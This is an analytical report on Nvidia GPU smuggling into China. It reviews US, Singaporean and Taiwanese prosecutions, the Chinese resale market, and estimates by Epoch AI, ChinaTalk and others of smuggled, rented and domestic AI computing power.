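| Case | Goods | Period of the alleged scheme | Charges | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro insiders | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks | 2023–2025 | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
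| EarthMade | Over $300 million of servers | 2023–2024 | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Indictment in September 2026, arrest in October |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | October 2024–May 2025 | Smuggling and unlawful export | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Yuan and Gong, linked to Hao Global | Nvidia GPUs, with no separate value | Not specified | Yuan: conspiracy to violate export controls; Gong: conspiracy to smuggle | Arrests in November and December 2025 |
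| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | September 2023–November 2025 | Violating export controls, smuggling, money laundering and conspiracy, in varying combinations | Indictment and arrests in November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | A $170 million order for 750 servers and a later order for 500; neither completed | From May 2023 | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | Criminal complaints in March 2026 |

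Some of these cases have since advanced in court. By December 2026, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, which had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

The sums in the table measure different things. The figure for the Supermicro case is what a front company paid, and only part of it is tied to specific shipments. The Hao Global figure includes exports that failed. Zheng, Kelly and English are not accused of getting any chips to China.

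**EarthMade** is the newest of these cases. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of Greg Lui, who owned EarthMade Computer, a small technology supplier near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would use them.

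*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received over $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally charge exporters to carry goods and do not pay for the goods, so these two were probably passing on somebody else's money. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, the alleged $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or around 8,500 GPUs if each server had eight.

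An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The announcements of the other cases in the table do not identify the government as the buyer. In the transaction Kovar describes, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official only that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. If prosecutors can prove that the state was the customer, the case will bear more directly on the military and surveillance uses that BIS gave as reasons for the controls.

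**Hao Global**, a company in the Houston area, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Theirs is one of the few cases in which anyone has admitted guilt. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to finance the GPU purchases. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

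The plea covered at least $160 million of GPUs, but most may never have reached China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 that did, based on the plea deal. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $160 million would have bought 5,300 to 6,400 GPUs. Failed exports and shipments to other destinations may explain much of the difference. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

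That investigation also led to charges against Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology firm in New York. Prosecutors allege that people working with Gong bought GPUs through intermediaries who said the GPUs were for American or other permitted users. Gong's workers then allegedly relabelled the GPUs in US warehouses with a made-up brand name. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and discussed what to tell the authorities after they detained a shipment. In December 2025 both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

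Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never took part in a real estate transaction despite its name, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used the company to buy GPUs, and that a third, Brian Raymond, supplied GPUs through an electronics company in Alabama. The shipments went through Malaysia and Thailand. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, is a Chinese national in Florida on a student visa.

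The indictment describes four exports or attempts. Two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is older and much slower than the H100, so Epoch AI counts the 400 as 126 H100e. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China. The operation was small compared with EarthMade's, though it allegedly lasted more than two years.

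**Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English** allegedly attempted a much larger scheme and failed. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English certified that the servers would not go to China and paid more than $20 million in advance. The seller became suspicious, the chip designer could not verify the Thai user, and the sale did not go ahead. A second order, placed through another Thai company in April 2024, also failed.

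The complaint quotes a message in which Kelly proposed telling potential partners about customers in China. Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Messages like this are valuable to prosecutors, who have to prove that the defendants knew where the servers would go. Without such messages, a buyer could blame the next company in the chain.

### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

American prosecutors can charge people for actions abroad, but they depend on other governments to arrest them there. Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases under their own laws.

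In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the suppliers of Dell and Supermicro servers, worth about $390 million, about who would ultimately use them. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's government said it was not certain whether they had stayed there. Because the alleged crime was lying to the suppliers, prosecutors do not need to prove that the GPUs reached China. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

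Epoch AI lists about 5,600 H100s under the name of Li Ming, one of the accused, and about 10,000 under Aperia, a cloud company. Their values add up to the same $390 million, and both counts work out at exactly $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI therefore probably calculated the counts from the value of the servers, and they would be too high if that value included much other equipment.

Taiwan's case involves fewer servers but newer chips. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted managers from local firms and the Taiwanese branches of international companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) puts the number charged at nine rather than eight, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers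 bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

Prosecutors allege that 74 of these servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight GPUs each, that would be 592 B300s, far fewer than in the Supermicro case. But the B300 had been on the market for only about a year when the indictment came, so Chinese buyers could apparently obtain smuggled chips close to Nvidia's best. The accused include an Nvidia employee, whereas the defendants in the American cases worked for server makers, resellers and other intermediaries.

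### The resale market in China

Once in China, many smuggled GPUs are sold fairly openly. In July 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and interviewed 11 sellers. The number of active sellers is uncertain because the two lists probably overlap and a shop that advertises an H100 doesn't necessarily have one in stock.

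Order sizes varied widely. Many of the sellers in the *Journal*'s report handled dozens of chips a month. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI's list of reported deals also includes a broker who called himself William, with 2,400 GPUs, and one who called himself Mike, with 4,800. A seller who handled 50 chips a month would need eight years to match Mike's figure. A few large brokers could outsell all the rest, so the number of sellers is a poor guide to the number of chips sold.

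Some buyers were not AI companies. William was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, at $50,000 per GPU, including the GPU's share of the server. Other large deals had similar prices per GPU. A seller named Leslie Zhou got $103 million for about 2,000 GPUs, or roughly $51,000 each, and Mike's 4,800 went for $230 million, or $48,000 each.

These prices were well above what the server makers charged. Epoch AI put the usual mark-up at 1.5 to 2 times the original price. The price of Zhou's GPUs, which had cost about $50 million, slightly more than doubled, while the price of Mike's, which had cost $180 million, rose by only 28%. Some of the difference may come from errors in the original prices, which are rough estimates. The mark-up isn't all profit, because it has to cover brokers, front companies, freight and the risk of losing a shipment.

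Sellers can work this openly because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips inside China is not illegal there. The United States claims authority over American chips wherever they go, so a sale from one Chinese company to another can still break US rules. But China opposes the US controls and has not made it a crime to violate them, so a seller in Shenzhen can advertise, sign contracts and talk to reporters with little fear of arrest at home.

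The seller does take some risks. BIS can add a company to the Entity List, and US prosecutors can charge individuals, who then have to avoid travelling to the United States. Zheng, who is from Hong Kong, was arrested in March 2026 and appeared before a judge in California the next day. Importing is also legally different from reselling, because someone who lies to Chinese customs about a shipment may break Chinese law.

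### The billion dollars after the H20 restriction

The smuggling market grew after the H20 restriction of April 2025. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted AI chips had reached China in the roughly three months after the restriction. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 24,000 GPUs, or 44,000 H100e.

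The newspaper found that the most popular chip on the black market was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and was widely available. One Chinese company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold nearly $400 million of chips in this period, which would be about 40% of the total. That is much more concentrated than the market of small shops found in the 2024 investigations, though the newspaper may have found it easier to trace a large seller.

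Some of these GPUs may be the same ones as those in the Supermicro indictment, so adding the newspaper's $1 billion to the indictment's $510 million could count many of them twice. The $510 million is what the front company paid for the servers. At Epoch AI's estimate of the usual mark-up, they would have sold in China for between $765 million and $1.02 billion, which could account for most or all of the newspaper's figure. The dates fit, and the article repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers, including those sold by Gate of the Era. But it also mentioned servers from Dell and Asus, and no public evidence shows how many of the Supermicro machines came through Company-1.

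Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall in July 2025, when the US agreed to allow H20 sales to China again. China then restricted H20 imports, so the expected legal supply did not return. It is unclear whether black-market sales recovered. The Taiwanese indictment suggests that at least some buyers had switched to the B300 by 2026.

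## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Nobody has a full count of the GPUs smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the total from court cases, press reports and assumptions about how much has stayed hidden. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk later put the total for all years at 452,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI put it at 660,000 by the end of 2025.

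All three used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain number, such as how many people sell smuggled chips, and calculates a total. It repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results. The interval depends on the researchers' assumptions as much as on their data, so the true figure could lie outside it more than 10% of the time.

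| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 | Number of sellers times sales per seller |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The 2024 estimate above, plus a simulation for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged cases, combined with sellers times sales |

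### Multiplying sellers by sales

Grunewald and Fist modelled two ways of getting chips into China. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers abroad and supply dealers in China. The researchers started with the roughly 70 dealers that *The Wall Street Journal* had found in 2024. They assumed that the true number could be between 38 and 150, and that each dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month each, which gives about 118,000 chips a year, most of the median estimate of 140,000.

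The result depends heavily on a few large dealers. Judging by press reports, the average dealer sold only about 200 chips per year. At that rate, 70 dealers would sell 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median. But the orders handled by Zhou, William and Mike alone add up to 9,200, so 14,000 is almost certainly too low. The size of the gap depends on how many orders that large reporters missed.

The other way is to set up a real cloud provider in Southeast Asia, order servers in bulk, and send some of them on to China. The researchers assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. For 2024, they gave a 75% chance that only the dealer trade took place, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. Bulk buying now looks more important than they estimated, because the largest alleged cases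 involve Southeast Asian companies that ordered billions of dollars of servers. But much of that hardware was from 2025, so the researchers may still have been right about 2024.

They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single GPU cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives about 98,000 GPUs, which Grunewald and Fist round to 100,000. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. The search is much better evidence that a market existed than of its size, because sellers can invent stock or list the same chips twice, and the figure describes what was on offer at one time rather than annual sales.

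Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected 5,500 chips to be smuggled in 2025 even if Chinese buyers tried to smuggle them on a large scale, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000. Later medians for that year, 216,000 chips from ChinaTalk and 280,000 from Epoch AI, are both above the top of that interval. The 2023 forecast predates US restrictions on the H800 and the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for smuggled chips.

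### From chips to computing power

The three headline figures use different units. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e and a B200 as roughly 2.5, so 100,000 smuggled chips could be anything from 30,000 to 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI put the estimates into both units:

| Year | Source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
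| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

ChinaTalk got its total by adding 140,000 H100e for 2024 to 312,000 for 2025. It counted each 2024 chip as one H100e because it assumed that nearly all of them were H100s and H200s. But about a third of the chips in Grunewald and Fist's model were A100s. Using 103,000 H100e for 2024 instead would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

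For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that about half the chips were B200s or B300s. The *Financial Times* report and the Supermicro indictment both support the assumption that a large share were B200s, but Epoch AI may slightly overstate the computing power of each one. Its figures for the two largest cases imply 2.53 H100e per B200, while the chip's rating under US export rules, about 36,000 TPP, implies 2.28. Using the lower number would cut about 20,000 H100e from those two cases.

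ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 by 30% after the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. Its simulation had given a median of 240,000 H100e, which rose to 312,000 when ChinaTalk raised the lower bound on smuggling. The increase of 72,000 is about half of what Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro servers, presumably because the simulation had already allowed for some undiscovered smuggling. Another indictment of that size could change the estimate again.

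### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted. The list excludes attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro insiders | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
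| Li Ming and Aperia, in Singapore | 15,600 | 15,600 | 6% |
| The brokers Mike, William and Leslie Zhou | 9,200 | 9,200 | 3% |
| Hao Global, ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and two very small sellers | 3,800 | 3,500 | 1% |
| Total given by Epoch AI | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The rows do not add up exactly because many of the counts are rounded. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89% of the computing power, but neither figure counts chips that arrived in China. The Supermicro figure covers everything the front company bought, whether or not it was diverted. The Megaspeed figure is the number of GPUs that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company. Without these two cases, the list would total about 30,000 H100e.

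Errors in the smaller entries matter much less. Even if all of those entries were wrong, the total would fall by only about a tenth.

### How much goes undetected

Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. If every allegation were true, and investigators and journalists had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 282,000 divided by 0.25, or about 1.13 million H100e. The median is less than half of that, mainly because Epoch AI discounts the allegations before allowing for undetected smuggling.

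The estimate assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, along with between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total to allow for inaccurate reports, using a median accuracy of 80%. The midpoints are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everything else. They add up to 191,000, which the 80% adjustment reduces to about 153,000.

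| Share of smuggling detected | Alleged total (282,000) divided by the share | Discounted total (153,000) divided by the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

At a detection rate of 25%, the discounted figure is fairly close to Epoch AI's 530,000. The remaining difference is probably because the simulation uses whole ranges of values, and the median of its results need not equal a total calculated from midpoints.

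The table also shows that the detection rate affects the total more than anything else does. Raising it from 10% to 60% with the same allegations divides the total by six, a range that covers most of Epoch AI's interval.

Epoch AI gives two versions of its assumption about the share of smuggling that has been detected. The main text has a median of 25% and a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, while a footnote has a median of 24.5% and an interval from 10% to 60%. The simulation probably used the footnote's figures. A lognormal distribution is a common way to model such a quantity, and its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That gives 24.5% for the footnote's interval, matching its stated median, but 28.3% for the main text's. The choice mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, since 80% detection would mean that little smuggling had escaped notice.

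Epoch AI based both medians partly on detection rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, reasoning that chip smuggling also leaves financial records. It argues that detecting a scheme is easier than stopping a shipment, because catching a smuggler once can lead investigators to years of earlier deals. The Supermicro indictment supports this, since it covers purchases over two years.

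But a tax office can demand records from people in its own country, and chip smugglers mostly work abroad. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single US export control officer handled investigations and inspections for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. This suggests a rate below 25%.

The size of the schemes, however, suggests a lower total. An order worth billions of dollars involves many employees, freight companies and banks, any of which could expose it, while a dealer with a suitcase of A100s may never attract attention. The share of chips detected could therefore be much higher than the share of cases. Suppose investigators had found half of the chips in very large schemes but only a tenth of those in smaller ones. The undiscounted list would then imply about 800,000 H100e, compared with 1.13 million at a uniform detection rate of 25%.

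### Combining two uncertain estimates

Epoch AI's other method starts with the dealers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. For 2025, it widened the range to 20 to 200 dealers because reporters had published less about the market that year. It also allowed for dealers as large as Gate of the Era between April and July 2025.

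Grunewald and Fist drew one average sales figure and applied it to every dealer, so a high draw made every dealer large at once. Epoch AI instead let sales vary between dealers, while also allowing sales across the whole market to be higher or lower together. It then assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through dealers and brokers whom journalists could find, and raised its estimate by about a fifth to include the rest. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

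Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging pairs of simulated results, giving more weight to the alleged cases because indictments contain actual quantities. The combined median is 660,000, while a weighted average of the two methods' medians, 530,000 and 700,000, would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because both methods sometimes produce very large totals, and averaging one of these with an ordinary result still gives a large number.

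Averaging also makes the interval too narrow, because it assumes that errors in one method tend to cancel errors in the other, and the two methods share some evidence. Both use the sales by Mike, William and Leslie Zhou, and the billion dollars of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may include Supermicro servers. If each simulated total came from one method or the other instead of an average, the interval would be roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million chips and the median about 590,000, assuming that both estimates are roughly lognormal and that the alleged cases get 60% of the weight.

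Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers brought more than 300,000 H100 equivalents into China, but its estimate based only on alleged cases leaves about a one in five chance that the total was lower. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands, but it gives little reason to prefer 660,000 to 450,000.

### Evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which lists its work up to November, includes no revised total but has a new check based on trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

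The missing $3.2 billion would correspond to about 100,000 GPUs at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case. That number, for Malaysia alone, is more than a fifth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's overall estimate. Some of the gap may have innocent explanations, since countries often record trade differently when goods pass through a third port such as Hong Kong, and not every server contains restricted GPUs. But the comparison also misses chips that smugglers declared to Chinese customs as something other than servers. The comparison makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely, but it doesn't give a reliable number.

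News about Megaspeed has both raised and lowered the estimate. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia, after visiting more warehouses, said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia did not say how many it had found there. If none of the 50,000 chips went to China, the discounted total at 25% detection would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e.

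But Grunewald also describes a report by *The Information* in which two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. This works out at about $31,000 per chip, so the two figures are at least compatible. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought, or whether other known cases already include some of them. If none were already included, the total on Epoch AI's list would rise from 157,000 to almost 400,000.

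Adding the 240,000 newly reported chips to the list and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake. It would raise the estimated total by nearly a million chips. Reports of 240,000 more chips would also mean that the public had learned about a larger share of smuggling than before, so the detection rate would have to rise too.

Epoch AI's two largest cases may also overlap. Epoch AI treated them as separate, partly because Megaspeed seemed to get its servers from Aivres and directly from Nvidia. In December 2026, however, US prosecutors alleged that Supermicro's co-founder had arranged for a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). With eight GPUs each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 GPUs. Even if all of these were B200s and Epoch AI counted each one twice, it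 would have overcounted by about 20,000 H100e, or 7% of the alleged total.

Other new cases are small by comparison. The September 2026 indictment of EarthMade's owner covers perhaps 8,500 GPUs, which would add about 5% to the number of chips on the list.

Counts from public records are smaller still. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy around 400 GPUs. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it would miss servers that smugglers labelled as ordinary computer parts. It considers its figures almost certainly too low.

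US officials have published values for individual smuggling cases but apparently no estimate of the total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang had previously insisted that there was no evidence of this. His admission makes it harder to argue that smuggling is negligible, but it doesn't help choose between the estimates.

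Customs officers catch only small amounts. In June 2026, Malaysia seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that would be 576 GPUs. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. Both seizures came after the period the three estimates cover, and nobody has yet published a comparable estimate for 2026.

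## How much do Chinese firms rent abroad, and is it more than is smuggled?

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about a million H100 equivalents (H100e) remotely. That would make rental China's largest source of AI computing power, more than twice as large as smuggling. But nobody outside the industry can see the contracts, and other estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter The Substrate, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

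### How ChinaTalk reached a million

ChinaTalk began with a list of known and reported clusters and estimated a size range for each. The range was narrow for INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, whose GPU count is public, and wide for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

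Only a small part of that million comes from deals with published chip counts. The documented rentals in use by then involved at most about 22,000 GPUs, or roughly 50,000 H100e. ByteDance's planned clusters with Aolani in Malaysia and in Indonesia would bring the total to about 150,000 H100e. The other 85% or so must come from ChinaTalk's guesses about the size of other clusters, such as ByteDance's with Oracle in Johor, and from the multiplier.

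Rentals from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud providers, are the least understood. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for capacity, but did not know how many providers had agreed. If most had, the estimate of a million could be far too low.

ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel long distances. This is probably wrong, since the GPUs exchange most of their data inside the data center, and Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia. One reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

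### King's floor and ceiling

To estimate the most computing power Chinese customers could be renting, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million. King then subtracted the capacity that cloud providers had set aside for the leading American AI developers, which left about 11 million. After sorting a category of smaller buyers, King arrived at about 9 million that anyone could rent.

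The 9 million figure is an upper limit based on supply. Chinese companies could only be renting that much if they had taken every available chip, leaving none for banks, universities or startups elsewhere. The low figure of 670,000 comes from reports of what Chinese companies rent, and King considers it much closer to the truth if those reports are accurate.

The ceiling still shows how small a share of the market Chinese customers would need. With about 7% of the available capacity, they would be renting 670,000 H100e, and with 11% they would reach ChinaTalk's figure of one million. Neither share seems implausible for customers that include several of the world's largest internet companies. With 18%, they would be renting 1.6 million, which matches the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling.

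### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk estimated rental as part of a count of all the AI computing power available to China:

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
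| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

Measured by computing power, Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese chips. Legal imports included about 1.5 million H20s, but these count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. The 116,000 H800s that China bought in 2023, before the US restricted them, provide half as much computing power as the H20s with less than a tenth as many chips.

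Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. China's AI companies, universities and government bodies together therefore had less than twice as much as OpenAI, even counting rented chips.

ChinaTalk's interval for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and the high ends of the four estimates, which are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. If their errors are independent, the same data would give an interval of roughly 2.2 million to 3.9 million.

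#### The estimate from demand

A second ChinaTalk article, by another writer, also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, but started from the work that China's AI systems do:

- Running finished models keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Companies that build models into their own software account for about 50,000 of these, while 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.
- If the chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for it.
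- Training needs about 298 million H100e-hours a year. The writer scaled this up from the training run that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, this takes another 128,000 H100e.
- Together that makes about 558,000. The writer assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

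The last step seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. The computing power in use is 237,000 H100e for running models and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing the total by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. The 20% is also a guess, and dividing the 558,000 by the writer's own range of 10% to 30% gives between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The writer acknowledged that the two articles might both be wrong, with errors that cancel out.

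Even a perfect estimate of demand for computing would be little help in estimating how much is rented, because running a chatbot takes the same number of operations whether its chips are smuggled, rented or made by Huawei.

#### Checks on the chips inside China

Customs data provide better evidence, though only for chips inside China. Epoch AI used them in October 2026 to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. Ten percent of a world total of 20 million H100e is 2 million, and ChinaTalk's figures for three sources of computing power inside China add up to 1.8 million. The two totals are only roughly comparable, because Epoch AI's data run into 2026, when the world total was already higher.

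China's share by number of chips is higher, at 18%, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The average AI chip in China must therefore have about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Renting is attractive partly because operators abroad can offer newer GPUs.

Another ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the government counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s. If it counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the total equals about 800,000. The 16-bit estimate is close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China.

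### Why smuggled chips are a third or a sixth of the total

Epoch AI describes its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total computing power, while ChinaTalk's figures put the smuggled share at 16%. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes. Epoch AI counted only chips inside China and left out rental. It also estimated more smuggling and fewer chips from other sources. The table changes one thing at a time:

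| Smuggled, H100e | Legal and Chinese-made, H100e | Rented, H100e | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 1.36 million (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 16% |
| 452,000 | 1.36 million | Left out | 25% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 1.36 million | Left out | 33% |
| 660,000 | 1.13 million (Epoch AI) | Left out | 37% |
| 660,000 | 1.13 million | 1.03 million | 23% |

Epoch AI says the 282,000 H100e in its list of alleged cases equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made, which implies that those legal and domestic chips total about 1.13 million H100e.

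How important rental looks also depends on what it is compared with. King writes that even a modest amount of rental could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. That percentage comes from comparing 670,000 rented H100e with the roughly 1.1 million that Chinese companies legally own. The ownership figure is close to the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Chinese ownership at just over 5% of the world total. Neither ownership figure includes smuggled chips. The same 670,000 would add only 37% to everything ChinaTalk counts inside China.

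Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. The other estimates are similar, with ChinaTalk's figures giving 52% and King's 670,000 combined with Epoch AI's 660,000 giving 49%. Researchers therefore agree more on the two routes' combined share than on which route is larger.

### Comparing the two routes

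Whether Chinese firms rented more than was smuggled depends on which pair of estimates one compares. The last column shows the chance that rental was larger, assuming both estimates are roughly lognormal with independent errors. King gave no interval around 670,000, so the calculation uses the relative spread of ChinaTalk's estimate.

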